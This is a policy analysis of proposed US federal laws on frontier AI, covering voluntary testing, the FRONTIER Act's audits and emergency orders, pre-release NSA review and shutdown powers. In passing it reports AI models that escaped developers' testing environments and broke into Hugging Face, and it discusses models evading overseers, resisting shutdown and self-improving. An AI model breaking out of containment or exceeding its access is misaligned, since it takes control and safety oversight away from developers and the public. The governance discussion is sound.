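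The main objection to all these arrangements is that a developer can refuse to take part, or withdraw after agreeing. The company with the most worrying internal results has the most to lose from an outside test, so the centre may never test the models that most need it. H.R. 9363 sets no notice period or consequence for leaving an agreement. The Senate bill's testing provisions explicitly do not require anyone to disclose anything.

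The sponsors of S. 3952 do not address this objection in their statements, but supporters can offer three answers. First, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements in May although no law required it, and stronger confidentiality protections might persuade others to join. Second, the centre can test a model that is already available without an agreement. In September 2025, for example, CAISI published a comparison of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with leading American ones. Third, H.R. 9363 requires the director to assess whether companies are adopting voluntary standards and what prevents them from doing so. Congress could use the findings to decide whether to go further, but it would have to ask for them because the centre's annual report need not include them.

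These answers are fairly good for released models and cooperative companies, but much weaker for models that a company has not released or uses only internally. The models that escaped at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped during tests, when an outside evaluator sees only what the company chooses to show. Public pressure may not help either, since the public may not know that such a model exists. Gottheimer and others would therefore make access compulsory.

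Several supporters of the voluntary centre also want binding rules. Obernolte co-wrote the Great American AI Act draft. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, asked Congress to pass S. 3952 and then legislation on workers and families. Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group, endorsed S. 3952 but opposes the Great American AI Act draft because it would override state laws. Its president, Brad Carson, said that restricting state lawmakers would be a "generational mistake", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

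Cantwell has moved furthest. In February she praised her bill for bringing experts together to develop "voluntary standards for AI". On 7 October she proposed that NIST write enforceable standards and that covered models be released only after an independent audit confirms they meet them, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). Her proposal has no legislative text yet. A committee aide said the penalties had not been decided and could be civil or criminal, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

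Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and could return as its chair in January, now that her party has won the Senate. A successor to S. 3952 would probably go to that committee. As chair, she could still advance it as a first step, but she would be well placed to add the binding standards and audits she left out in February.

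## The case for federal disclosure duties with outside verification

Cantwell's plan has no legislative text, but the House already has a full bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026 with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. Large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework, hire outsiders to check their compliance, and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. They would not need permission to release a model, although the Commerce Secretary could suspend one in an emergency.

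### Why supporters want disclosure and private checks

The government has too few specialists to follow every frontier model through training, testing and use inside the company. Congress gave CAISI at most $10 million for fiscal 2026, while a developer in the bill's top tier would have spent at least a thousand times that on AI over three years. The bill would make developers pay for most of the checking and leave officials to read the results and pursue the worrying ones. In *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment called this "a very good way to build capacity beyond exec branch scrambles fast".

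Verifiers would still recruit from the same small pool of specialists as CAISI and the AI companies, so the bill would not end the shortage. But it would bring in industry money, which does not depend on an annual vote in Congress.

Developers also hold most of the evidence, and a voluntary tester sees what the company offers. Under the bill, an auditor could ask for any record, system or employee reasonably necessary to the audit, and a developer that refused could face a fine. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and co-sponsor, pointed to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week and called the breakout "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

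A third argument is that testing methods change quickly, so a test that Congress wrote into law now could be useless in two years. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that has promoted private verification for years, praised the bill for setting a general goal and letting competing verifiers improve their methods. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, said, "Trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work." Officials could tighten the minimum requirements each year, and the published reports would give Congress evidence for deciding whether to go further. However, verifiers need a workable method before they can judge anyone.

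The sponsors also say the bill would help industry. Obernolte said it would give developers "clear rules of the road", and Trahan promised them "a single, clear national standard to build on". Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, said large AI developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and third-party auditing (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Supporting those ideas does not commit any developer to this bill. Two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the June draft on which the bill is based.

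Several endorsers had reservations. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", but saw flaws in it and described passing it as "a pretty heavy lift". The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which works on outside auditing, wanted clearer audit provisions. In *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026), a Los Angeles Times columnist considered the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but doubted that it would entirely satisfy either safety advocates or big technology companies.

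### From the June draft to the July bill

The duties first appeared in the Great American AI Act, the discussion draft of 4 June. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan wrote in an accompanying article that AI policy could only be "built to last if it's written by both parties". Trahan's office said in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the aim was to turn the leading state laws on transparency, auditing and whistleblowers into national standards.

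Many Democrats and advocacy groups disliked the broad limit on state AI laws that came with the federal disclosure duties. The co-chairs of a House commission on AI, including the California Democrat Ted Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, was another early critic.

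The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the text. They also split it, because a single 269-page bill could have gone to as many as eight House committees. The FRONTIER Act contains the parts that concern the Commerce Department. By August, Public Knowledge supported the act, according to a release carried by Capitol Releases.

The changes went well beyond state law, as a comparison of the June draft from the U.S. House of Representatives with the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows:

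| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Size tests | revenue in the previous calendar year | revenue and AI spending over 36 months |
| Official in charge | director of CAISI | new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Outside checks | one review of both compliance and adequacy | annual compliance audit; separate adequacy review for the largest developers |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
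| Emergency orders | no section on them | suspension or restriction by the Commerce Secretary |
| Whistleblowers | protection against retaliation | no provision |
| Authorised money | $100 million a year for three years | none |

The whistleblower protection may have been dropped because of the split, since another committee could claim jurisdiction over it. The July bill would let an employee report an incident confidentially, as any member of the public could, but would not protect that employee from dismissal.

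The July bill does not mention CAISI. It would create an Under Secretary to write the rules, receive the reports and license verifiers. Obernolte's other bill, H.R. 9363, would make CAISI a testing centre without regulatory powers. If Congress passed both bills, the regulator would be separate from the government's main AI testers.

The bill authorises no money, which weakens the argument about government capacity. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to issue three sets of regulations, on frameworks, verifiers and changes to models, and would then have to review incident reports. Fees from developers would cover only the cost of registration. Congress could appropriate money for the rest, but the bill does not specify an amount.

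### Three tiers of developer

The bottom tier covers every frontier developer. A "large" frontier developer must also have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the preceding 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. These totals include affiliates. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below.

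The spending total covers development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation. Companies would recalculate both totals on the first day of every month, so a fast-growing developer could move into a higher tier mid-year.

Consider two invented companies that have each trained a frontier model. Over 36 months, Company A had revenue of $60 million and spent $1.5 billion on AI development, which makes it a large frontier developer. Company B had revenue of $8 billion and spent $12 billion, which makes it a very large one. Both must:

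- publish a transparency report whenever they release a new or substantially modified frontier model;
- report critical safety incidents;
- write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework;
- send the Under Secretary a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months;
- hire an outside auditor every year and publish the findings;
- register every year, disclose their major owners and pay a fee.

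Company B must also:

- retain a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) to assess whether its controls are adequate, with a report at least every six months;
- give the IVO unredacted records and access to staff and systems;
- answer the IVO's recommended corrections in writing within 14 days;
- send the Under Secretary its own account of each assessment within 30 days, with the IVO's opinion of its response;
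- publish a summary and a redacted copy of each assessment.

The spending test covers companies that the states treat as small. Company A would need a federal framework and audit, even though its revenue is far below the $500 million a year that triggers the main state duties. But a company must pass both tests to enter a tier, so one that had spent $12 billion on AI and earned only $40 million would stay in the bottom tier and need no framework, audit or registration.

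The duties would take effect in stages. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, transparency reports would be required immediately, because the bill sets no later start date. The regulations would be due by 28 December 2027. Companies A and B would need frameworks, auditors and registrations by 1 July 2028. Company B's adequacy review duty would begin a year after the Under Secretary first licensed an IVO with capacity to take a client, and would never begin if no such IVO appeared.

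### The framework and the annual audit

A framework must cover nine subjects, most of which also appear in the state laws. The developer must explain how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, assesses its models against them, and uses the results to decide whether to release a model or use it internally. It must also describe its internal governance and how it uses outside assessors, protects model weights, responds to incidents, draws on accepted industry and international practices, and keeps the framework up to date.

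The June draft had a tenth subject, the risk from internal use of a model, including a model that gets around its overseers. The July list omits it, but the regulations could restore it because the nine subjects are a minimum.

Those regulations are the main improvement on the state acts, which let a developer adopt an undemanding framework. California's act, for example, sets no minimum amount of outside evaluation, but the Under Secretary could set one for every large developer and raise it as methods improve.

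A drafting gap might give a company room to resist the regulations. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, says that frameworks must conform to the regulations. But the section of the bill that imposes the framework duty lists only the nine subjects and does not mention the regulations, and its penalties apply to violations of "this section". A court would probably treat the regulations as binding anyway, because they would otherwise serve no purpose, but adding one sentence to the bill would remove the doubt.

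A developer would review its framework every year. If it made a significant change, it would have to publish a justification within 30 days. As under the state laws, it could weaken the framework if it explained why, but not below the minimum the regulations set.

The annual compliance audit tests whether the developer has substantially followed its framework. The auditor needs no federal licence but must have relevant experience, and neither side may hold a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result. The developer may also restrict copying or note-taking and require the auditor to read sensitive material on site.

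The auditor's report must describe any material departure from the framework and the reasons for it. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have the power to carry it out. The developer would have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Readers would therefore learn something about the developer even if it passed the audit.

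Federal officials would see more than the public, but the bill is inconsistent about how much. One clause gives the Under Secretary and the Attorney General only the redacted audit report. Another requires a developer that redacts anything it publishes under the same section to send the Under Secretary the full version. The second clause improves on the state acts, under which companies only have to keep the full text for five years.

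### Transparency reports, registration and penalties

A transparency report covers mostly the same topics as one under the state laws. A developer may delay publication when it supplies a model confidentially for security reasons, provided it sends the report to the Under Secretary first. The risk assessments in the report are those the developer conducts under its framework. A bottom-tier company does not need a framework, so its reports could be short.

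The federal ban on false statements is narrower than the states' bans. It covers only knowing misstatements in a transparency report and exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A misleading claim about catastrophic risk in a blog post or speech would break California's law but not the federal ban. A separate penalty applies when a very large developer misrepresents its IVO's findings to the government.

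The registration requirement resembles those in New York and Illinois but calls for more information about owners. A privately held developer would have to name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did so in the previous five years. A publicly traded developer would have to name only holders of 50% or more. The Under Secretary would publish the list of registered companies, but registration would involve no judgement about whether their models are safe. A large developer that developed or operated a frontier model without registering would face a penalty of $10,000 a day, ten times the states' figure.

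The federal bill's other penalties could become much larger than California's. Both set a maximum of $1 million per violation, but the federal bill counts each day of a continuing violation separately. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue that went without a required framework for a year could owe up to $365 million, or about 1.8% of that revenue, compared with a ceiling of 3% in the EU.

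For Company A, sixty days of penalties at the maximum rate would equal three years of its revenue. The penalties also apply to bottom-tier developers, which the state penalty sections exempt. However, a single false statement might count as only one violation, and a $1 million penalty would mean little to Company B.

The US Attorney General, or any state attorney general who had opted in to receive the reports, could sue for penalties or an injunction. A federal suit would pause a state suit over the same violations. State officials could therefore act if federal ones did nothing, but a federal administration could take over a case it wanted to control.

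### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The compliance audit checks whether a company kept its promises. Company B's IVO has the harder job of judging whether the company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as safeguards adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

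In its simplest form, the test multiplies the harm from a catastrophe by its probability and compares the result with the expected benefit. Suppose a model is expected to bring $5 billion in benefits but could contribute to a cyberattack costing $1 trillion. The expected loss equals the benefit if the probability of the attack is 0.5%. An assessor who puts the probability at 0.1% calculates an expected loss of $1 billion and passes the model, while one who puts it at 1% calculates a loss of $10 billion and fails it.

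There is no record of past disasters for choosing between those estimates. A drug regulator also weighs benefits against risks, but it has clinical trials to work from. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published the month before the bill was introduced, listed evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and certified assessors among the things that did not yet exist.

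Benefits are no easier to estimate. The developer will usually have the best forecast of them, but also a reason to overstate them. The bill does not specify whether the company's profits count, how to weigh lives against money, or what alternative the assessor should compare release with. The choice of alternative matters because if a competitor already sells a similar model, releasing another may add little benefit, even if customers will pay billions for it.

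The test also compares total expected benefits with total expected losses, so it allows more danger from a more valuable model. Better measurement would not fix this. Suppose the model's expected benefits were $50 billion and the chance of the $1 trillion attack were 1%. The expected loss would be $10 billion, so the model would pass easily. A further safeguard might cost $100 million and halve the risk, saving $5 billion in expected losses. The definition would not require that safeguard, even though it would be worth having.

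Supporters could reply that the alternatives have problems too. A ban on any catastrophic risk would stop almost all frontier development, and a fixed limit on the probability of catastrophe would need the same uncertain estimates. The test would at least require someone outside the company to sign a written judgement. The Under Secretary could also set minimum requirements for assessments, so verifiers might rely on more concrete questions, such as whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen and whether its safeguards withstand an attack.

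Company B would not have to change its safeguards just because they were found inadequate. It would have to describe what it had done or planned to do about the IVO's recommendations, and the IVO would have seven days to give an opinion on whether that was enough. The bill does not itself require corrective action, but it directs the Under Secretary to write rules on when such action is mandatory. The emergency order is the bill's clearest power to stop a company.

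Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to have tools to press companies to close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Americans for Responsible Innovation objects more strongly, because developers would still decide whether to release models that pose a serious threat.

### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power would apply to developers in all three tiers. An IVO that found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary could act without a referral.

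The first step is a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger is too imminent. The order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, at which the Secretary must show adequate evidence. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request.

If the Secretary served an order on 1 March, the developer would have until 11 March to request a hearing. If it asked on the last day, a decision would be due by 10 April, and the order would lapse on 15 April unless the Secretary had replaced it with a final one. An immediate request could shorten the order to 37 days, because the order also lapses a week after the decision.

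A final order requires a written finding that states its factual basis. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times with a new finding based on current facts. In the example, a final order issued on 15 April would run until 14 July. The Secretary must lift an order once the developer meets its conditions or the imminent risk has passed.

Courts could not review a provisional order while it was in force, except on a claim that the law or the Secretary's authority violated the Constitution. A developer could therefore lose up to 45 days of work on a model before a judge considered the evidence. The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, DC, but the order would normally stay in effect during the case. The court could overturn an order that was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful, a standard that usually favours the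 government on technical questions.

Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violations could bring up to ten years in prison. An order would also cover modified versions of the model and, by default, later models trained largely on its outputs. It would be much less effective for a model whose weights the company had already published, because anyone else who had downloaded a copy would be bound only if they knew of the order and acted together with the developer.

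It is unclear how early the Secretary could act. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. On a literal reading, a risk can be present long before the harm is near, so the power may reach further than Fathom's criticism implies. A developer would argue that "imminent" requires more than a present risk, and the courts would have to decide.

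The section would also bar any other federal official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. The Secretary would have to send every order to Congress within three days and publish final orders with any necessary redactions. An administration that wanted to punish a company it disliked would have to give a written reason that a court could eventually review.

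### Trahan's outline of 19 November

The House referred the July bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and, for some provisions, to the Science Committee. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no later action as of 9 September. A week later, according to Saxena, Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing in November and a combined package ready for a floor vote in December. Whether the hearing took place is unverified.

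After the election Trahan changed course without him, and on 19 November she released a section-by-section outline of a new version that would let stricter state laws stand. According to Politico, as summarised by Lau and colleagues, it would also broaden the reporting of safety incidents. Developers would face new disclosure duties and audits over recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build their own successors largely without human help.

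The July bill covers such systems only indirectly. A developer must issue a transparency report when it makes a model available to outsiders, so a model used only to build its successor would never require one. It would appear in the confidential summaries of risk from internal use and, at a very large developer, in the IVO's assessments. The public might learn of it from a redacted assessment, or not until the successor was released.

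An auditor could use ordinary methods to check some relevant facts, such as who approved a training run or whether employees reviewed code that an AI system wrote. Judging whether humans were losing control of the process would be much harder, and the Institute for Security and Technology listed measures of recursive self-improvement among the things that did not yet exist. The legal wording will have to specify which developers owe the new duties, how much AI involvement triggers them, and whether the disclosures go to the public or only to officials.

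Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on 29 November that Trahan had not released the full text. As of 1 December, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, so the July text remained the only complete version with both their names on it.

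## The case for government testing before release and power to halt

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer could release a model even after its verifier told it that its safeguards were inadequate, unless later regulations or an emergency order stopped the release. The sponsors of several other bills want to close that gap. Some of the bills would have federal officials examine the most capable models before public release. Others would let officials order a company to shut a model down, or would ban some kinds of AI.

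### Why disclosure might not be enough

Much of the law on dangerous activities takes effect after harm is done. If a chemical plant explodes, insurance, bonds and compensation funds pay the victims. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, points out that these tools all assume someone can pay for the harm afterwards, which is not true of a catastrophe. The article therefore calls for licensing, independent testing before deployment and legal authority to halt an activity in time.

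Some releases are also irreversible, because a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies people have downloaded. If testers find that such a model helps with making a pathogen, the finding is far more useful before publication than after. The argument is weaker for harms that courts can compensate, such as those from a faulty product recommendation, so it supports a review limited to a few extreme dangers better than a general licence for AI.

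Gottheimer adds that private testers cannot replace the government. He said in November that outside organisations can help developers assess their models but lack the necessary capacity and security clearances, according to MeriTalk. Testers need clearances because judging whether a model gives useful help with a weapon requires knowing which steps are hard, and some of that knowledge is classified.

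Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* proposes that the government check AI developers first, because no independent private market for this exists yet, and hand the job over gradually if a healthy market develops. The FRONTIER Act instead postpones its adequacy reviews until a licensed verifier is available. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that there are only about five frontier labs, few enough that government assessments could be faster and more independent than a private system built from scratch.

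Disclosure also works only if someone acts on it. Customers, investors or an attorney general may need months to respond to a worrying report, while an attacker can use the model the day it is released. Rep. Josh Gottheimer made a similar complaint about the June executive order, saying its "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). He accepted that Anthropic had worked with the government on its Mythos model, but said nobody could trust every developer to do the same.

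The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, agrees. Its roadmap, published in November, calls for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, according to Lau and colleagues.

### What the bills would let officials do

Congress has seen this idea before. A bill from December 2024 would have created an AI Safety Review Office and prohibited the deployment of risky models, according to AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), but it lapsed. The current bills give officials very different powers:

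| Bill | Lead agency | Developer's main duty | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure A.I. Development Act (Warner) | National Security Agency | give access 21 days before release | none based on test results |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Department of Energy | take part in testing | only if the developer does not take part |
| American AI Security Act (Gottheimer, Lawler) | National Security Agency | give access, wait 30 to 60 days, follow recommendations | yes, before release |
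| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | Department of Homeland Security | keep the ability to shut the system down | yes, after an incident |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | a new agency | do not release superintelligence | a ban written into law |

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) in July. The bill would require a developer to give the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and much of the government's cybersecurity work, a frontier model's weights and the software needed to run it. The NSA would respond with security guidance, which the developer could ignore. Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) described the bill as mandatory government testing, but the duty in the text is to provide access.

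Even so, this would be the first federal mandate for access before release, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. A developer that withheld a model would have seven days after a notice of violation to withdraw it from the market and hand it over. After that, the fine would be at least $100,000 a day. A year of fines at that minimum would total $36.5 million, less than 0.2% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year.

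Warner's SAFE AI Act, announced in the same month, has a similar name but a different purpose. Crowell & Moring lists it among proposals on frontier model safety, but Warner's announcement, carried by Capitol Releases, says it is meant to combat AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. Under the bill, NIST would lead a process for testing and verifying models.

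Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a stricter access rule in September 2025. It would apply to developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The Energy Department could demand their code, training data and weights, and a developer that refused could not release its system. The minimum fine would be $1 million a day.

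Yet the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would prohibit release based on whether a developer participates in testing, not on the results. The developer would receive a formal report identifying the risks, but if it had cooperated fully, nothing in the operative sections would stop it from releasing a system that had failed every test. The bill also does not specify whether the developer must wait for testing to finish before releasing the system.

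Hawley and Blumenthal intend the programme to inform a later law. Within 360 days, the Energy Secretary would have to use the test results to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight, covering options such as licensing. The programme would also develop options, "including potential nationalization", for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

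Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would make a model's release depend on the findings of a government review. He announced the bill on 18 September and introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. Before first releasing a covered model, or releasing a substantially modified one, a developer would have to give the NSA access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. Reviewers would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

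The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with one possible extension of 30 more. The developer would then generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. If the government had not finished its review by the deadline, the developer could release the model. MeriTalk's account does not list loss of control among the subjects of review, although the summer's incidents drew attention to that danger.

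The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026) would require some companies to be able to stop a released AI system running, cut off its users or shut it down completely. It would apply to a company that offers outsiders a system developed with more than $100 million of computing power, and that earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach.

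The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after determining that a serious incident had occurred. The order would have to be proportionate, so officials might first have a company disable one capability or limit access. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* says the company would carry out the order itself and officials would get no direct access to its servers. Defying an order could cost a company $20 million a day.

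Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, describes the power as covering any model that "poses a catastrophic risk". The act's text is narrower, because the Secretary can use the power only after an incident. It also excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have covered the breach that prompted the act.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would give officials the least discretion. Crowell & Moring report that it would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes a permanent ban on development as well as deployment.

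Published accounts differ on which systems the ban covers. The sponsors' summary, as quoted by WLRN, refers to systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" or that could dominate humans. Crowell & Moring lists abilities such as accelerating AI research, getting into secured systems without authorisation and continuing to run when a person tries to shut the system down. The ban may already cover the models that broke into Hugging Face if one of these abilities is enough, but it may cover no existing system if all of them are required.

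Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who co-sponsored the Sanders–Casar bill, plans another proposal that would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of their own proposal in November. We have not verified whether it would let the government hold back a model.

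Lieu's bill has gained the most from the election. House Democrats chose him as caucus chair, their fourth-highest post, on 18 November. He wants the bill passed before this Congress ends, but it was still in the Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu cites polling, without naming the pollster, in which 86% of voters supported requiring companies to keep a shutdown capability. The other half of his bill would let officials use that capability, and support for that could be lower.

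### The comparison with drug approval

Drugs are the best-known case of government review before sale. Since 1938, American companies have had to file a safety application before selling a new drug. At first, the application took effect after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960 the agency received one for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept finding the evidence incomplete, which prevented automatic approval. The drug was still not on sale in the United States when doctors in Europe and Australia linked it to severe birth defects.

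Since Congress changed the law in 1962, a company has needed FDA approval before selling a drug, and has had to show that the drug works as well as that it is safe. Gottheimer's bill follows the older rule, under which a product can go on sale if the government runs out of time. Under that rule, Kelsey could restart the clock by asking for more evidence. If a developer sent incomplete records, it would matter a good deal whether the NSA could do the same.

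A drug company starts with laboratory and animal studies. It then files a plan for human trials and waits 30 days, during which the FDA can put the trials on hold. The trials usually run in three phases over several years. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the FDA aims to finish a standard review in ten months and a priority review in six, after an initial 60-day filing period. If the FDA misses its target, the company must still wait for approval before selling the drug.

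Economists disagree about what the 1962 drug law achieved. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Sam Peltzman (1973) found that the flow of new drugs fell by more than half, and found little evidence that the law had spared patients ineffective ones. Critics replied that the decline had begun before the law and had also occurred in other countries. The harm prevented is harder to count than the drugs delayed. Thalidomide is an exception because other countries sold it and recorded the results. There would be no such comparison for an AI model that no company released anywhere.

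The evidence on the speed of review is better. From 1992 the FDA collected fees from drug companies to hire more reviewers, and in return committed to faster review targets. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that quicker access saved at least 140,000 life-years, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons led to the loss of at most about 56,000. This result supports paying for more reviewers, but it does not settle whether review itself is worthwhile.

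Review deadlines may themselves create risk. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data. If the effect is real, it should be a concern in designing a 30-day review of a frontier model, because the NSA's reviewers would have much less time than the FDA's and would lose their power to object once the deadline passed.

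The analogy with drug approval fails in several ways. A drug's formula stays fixed after approval, but a developer can retrain a model, connect it to new tools or change its safeguards from one week to the next. Gottheimer's bill addresses this by covering "substantial modifications", a term that regulations would have to define. A broad definition would hold up routine improvements for a month, while a narrow one would let a company make many small changes that together produced a model the NSA had never seen.

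A model can also do damage before its release. The model behind the Hugging Face breach was unreleased, so a review timed to its release would have come too late. The FDA's 30-day wait before human trials is a closer parallel, because it comes before anyone is exposed. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill comes nearest to such a wait. It would cover developers as soon as they take steps to begin training, and the Energy Department could ask for the model then, but the bill would not forbid internal use in the meantime.

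A clean test result is also weaker evidence of safety for a frontier model than for a drug. A drug trial measures effects in people like those who will take the drug. With a frontier model, the worst harm may come from a rare user who spends months finding a way around its safeguards, and most of the victims may never have used the model. Reviewers could more easily show that a model has a dangerous ability than that it lacks one.

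Lieu compares his bill with recalls of contaminated food, hazardous toys and defective cars. The comparison fits the Kill Switch Act better than one with drug approval would, because American carmakers certify their own vehicles and regulators step in when a defect appears. Recalling a model that runs on the developer's servers could be quicker than recalling cars, because the developer can switch it off for everyone at once.

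### Objections and replies

Companies would object first to the delay. President Trump wrote on 14 September that strongly implemented regulation would drive the industry's leaders "into oblivion and bankruptcy", WLRN reports, and Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress could not rush AI legislation. Sixty days is short compared with a drug review, but a company that made three substantial modifications a year would be under review for about half the year if each review took the full 60 days. It could keep selling the previous version during that time.

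Gottheimer replied that his bill "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation" but about deploying it safely, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. The deadline is a more useful answer than this assurance because it limits how long a slow agency can delay a developer. Delay can also harm security, since a model that finds flaws in software helps the people who repair them. Warner's bill would reduce that harm by letting operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure test a model against their own systems before its release.

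A second worry is leaks, since each set of weights handed to an agency is another copy that a foreign intelligence service could steal. Warner's bill would require developers to give the NSA access to the weights, and Hawley and Blumenthal's would let the Energy Department ask for them. Gottheimer's point about clearances partly answers this worry, since NSA staff handle secrets every day. But in 2016 and 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the NSA, and criminals and governments soon used them in attacks around the world. Testing a model on the developer's own secured computers would avoid making a copy, though the developer might then be able to watch the tests.

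A government could use the power to halt a model to punish the company that made it. An NSA review would be largely secret, so outsiders could not easily tell whether a recommendation reflected a real danger or a president's dislike of the company. The Kill Switch Act is more open, since the Secretary must report each order to Congress, but its orders have no expiry date. A company that received an order on 1 March would have until 3 March to ask the same Secretary to reconsider, and would have to comply in the meantime. If the Secretary had not replied by 8 March, the request would fail. The company would also have until 30 April to challenge the order in a federal appeals court.

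Lieu answers that officials already act without a proper procedure. In June the Commerce Department's use of export controls took two Anthropic models offline, and he argues that emergencies are "the wrong time to invent procedure". His bill would give officials a graduated procedure but, unlike the FRONTIER Act, has no clause stopping them from using other powers instead.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and a federal court in Washington would decide, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. The department would have to show an imminent risk of harm on about the scale that the state laws call catastrophic. A court would be harder for a president to misuse, but it might take days to rule when officials needed to act sooner. The proposal also comes from a company it would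 regulate. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a "fair and clearly defined procedure" for restricting or pausing deployment, which either a court or an agency could provide.

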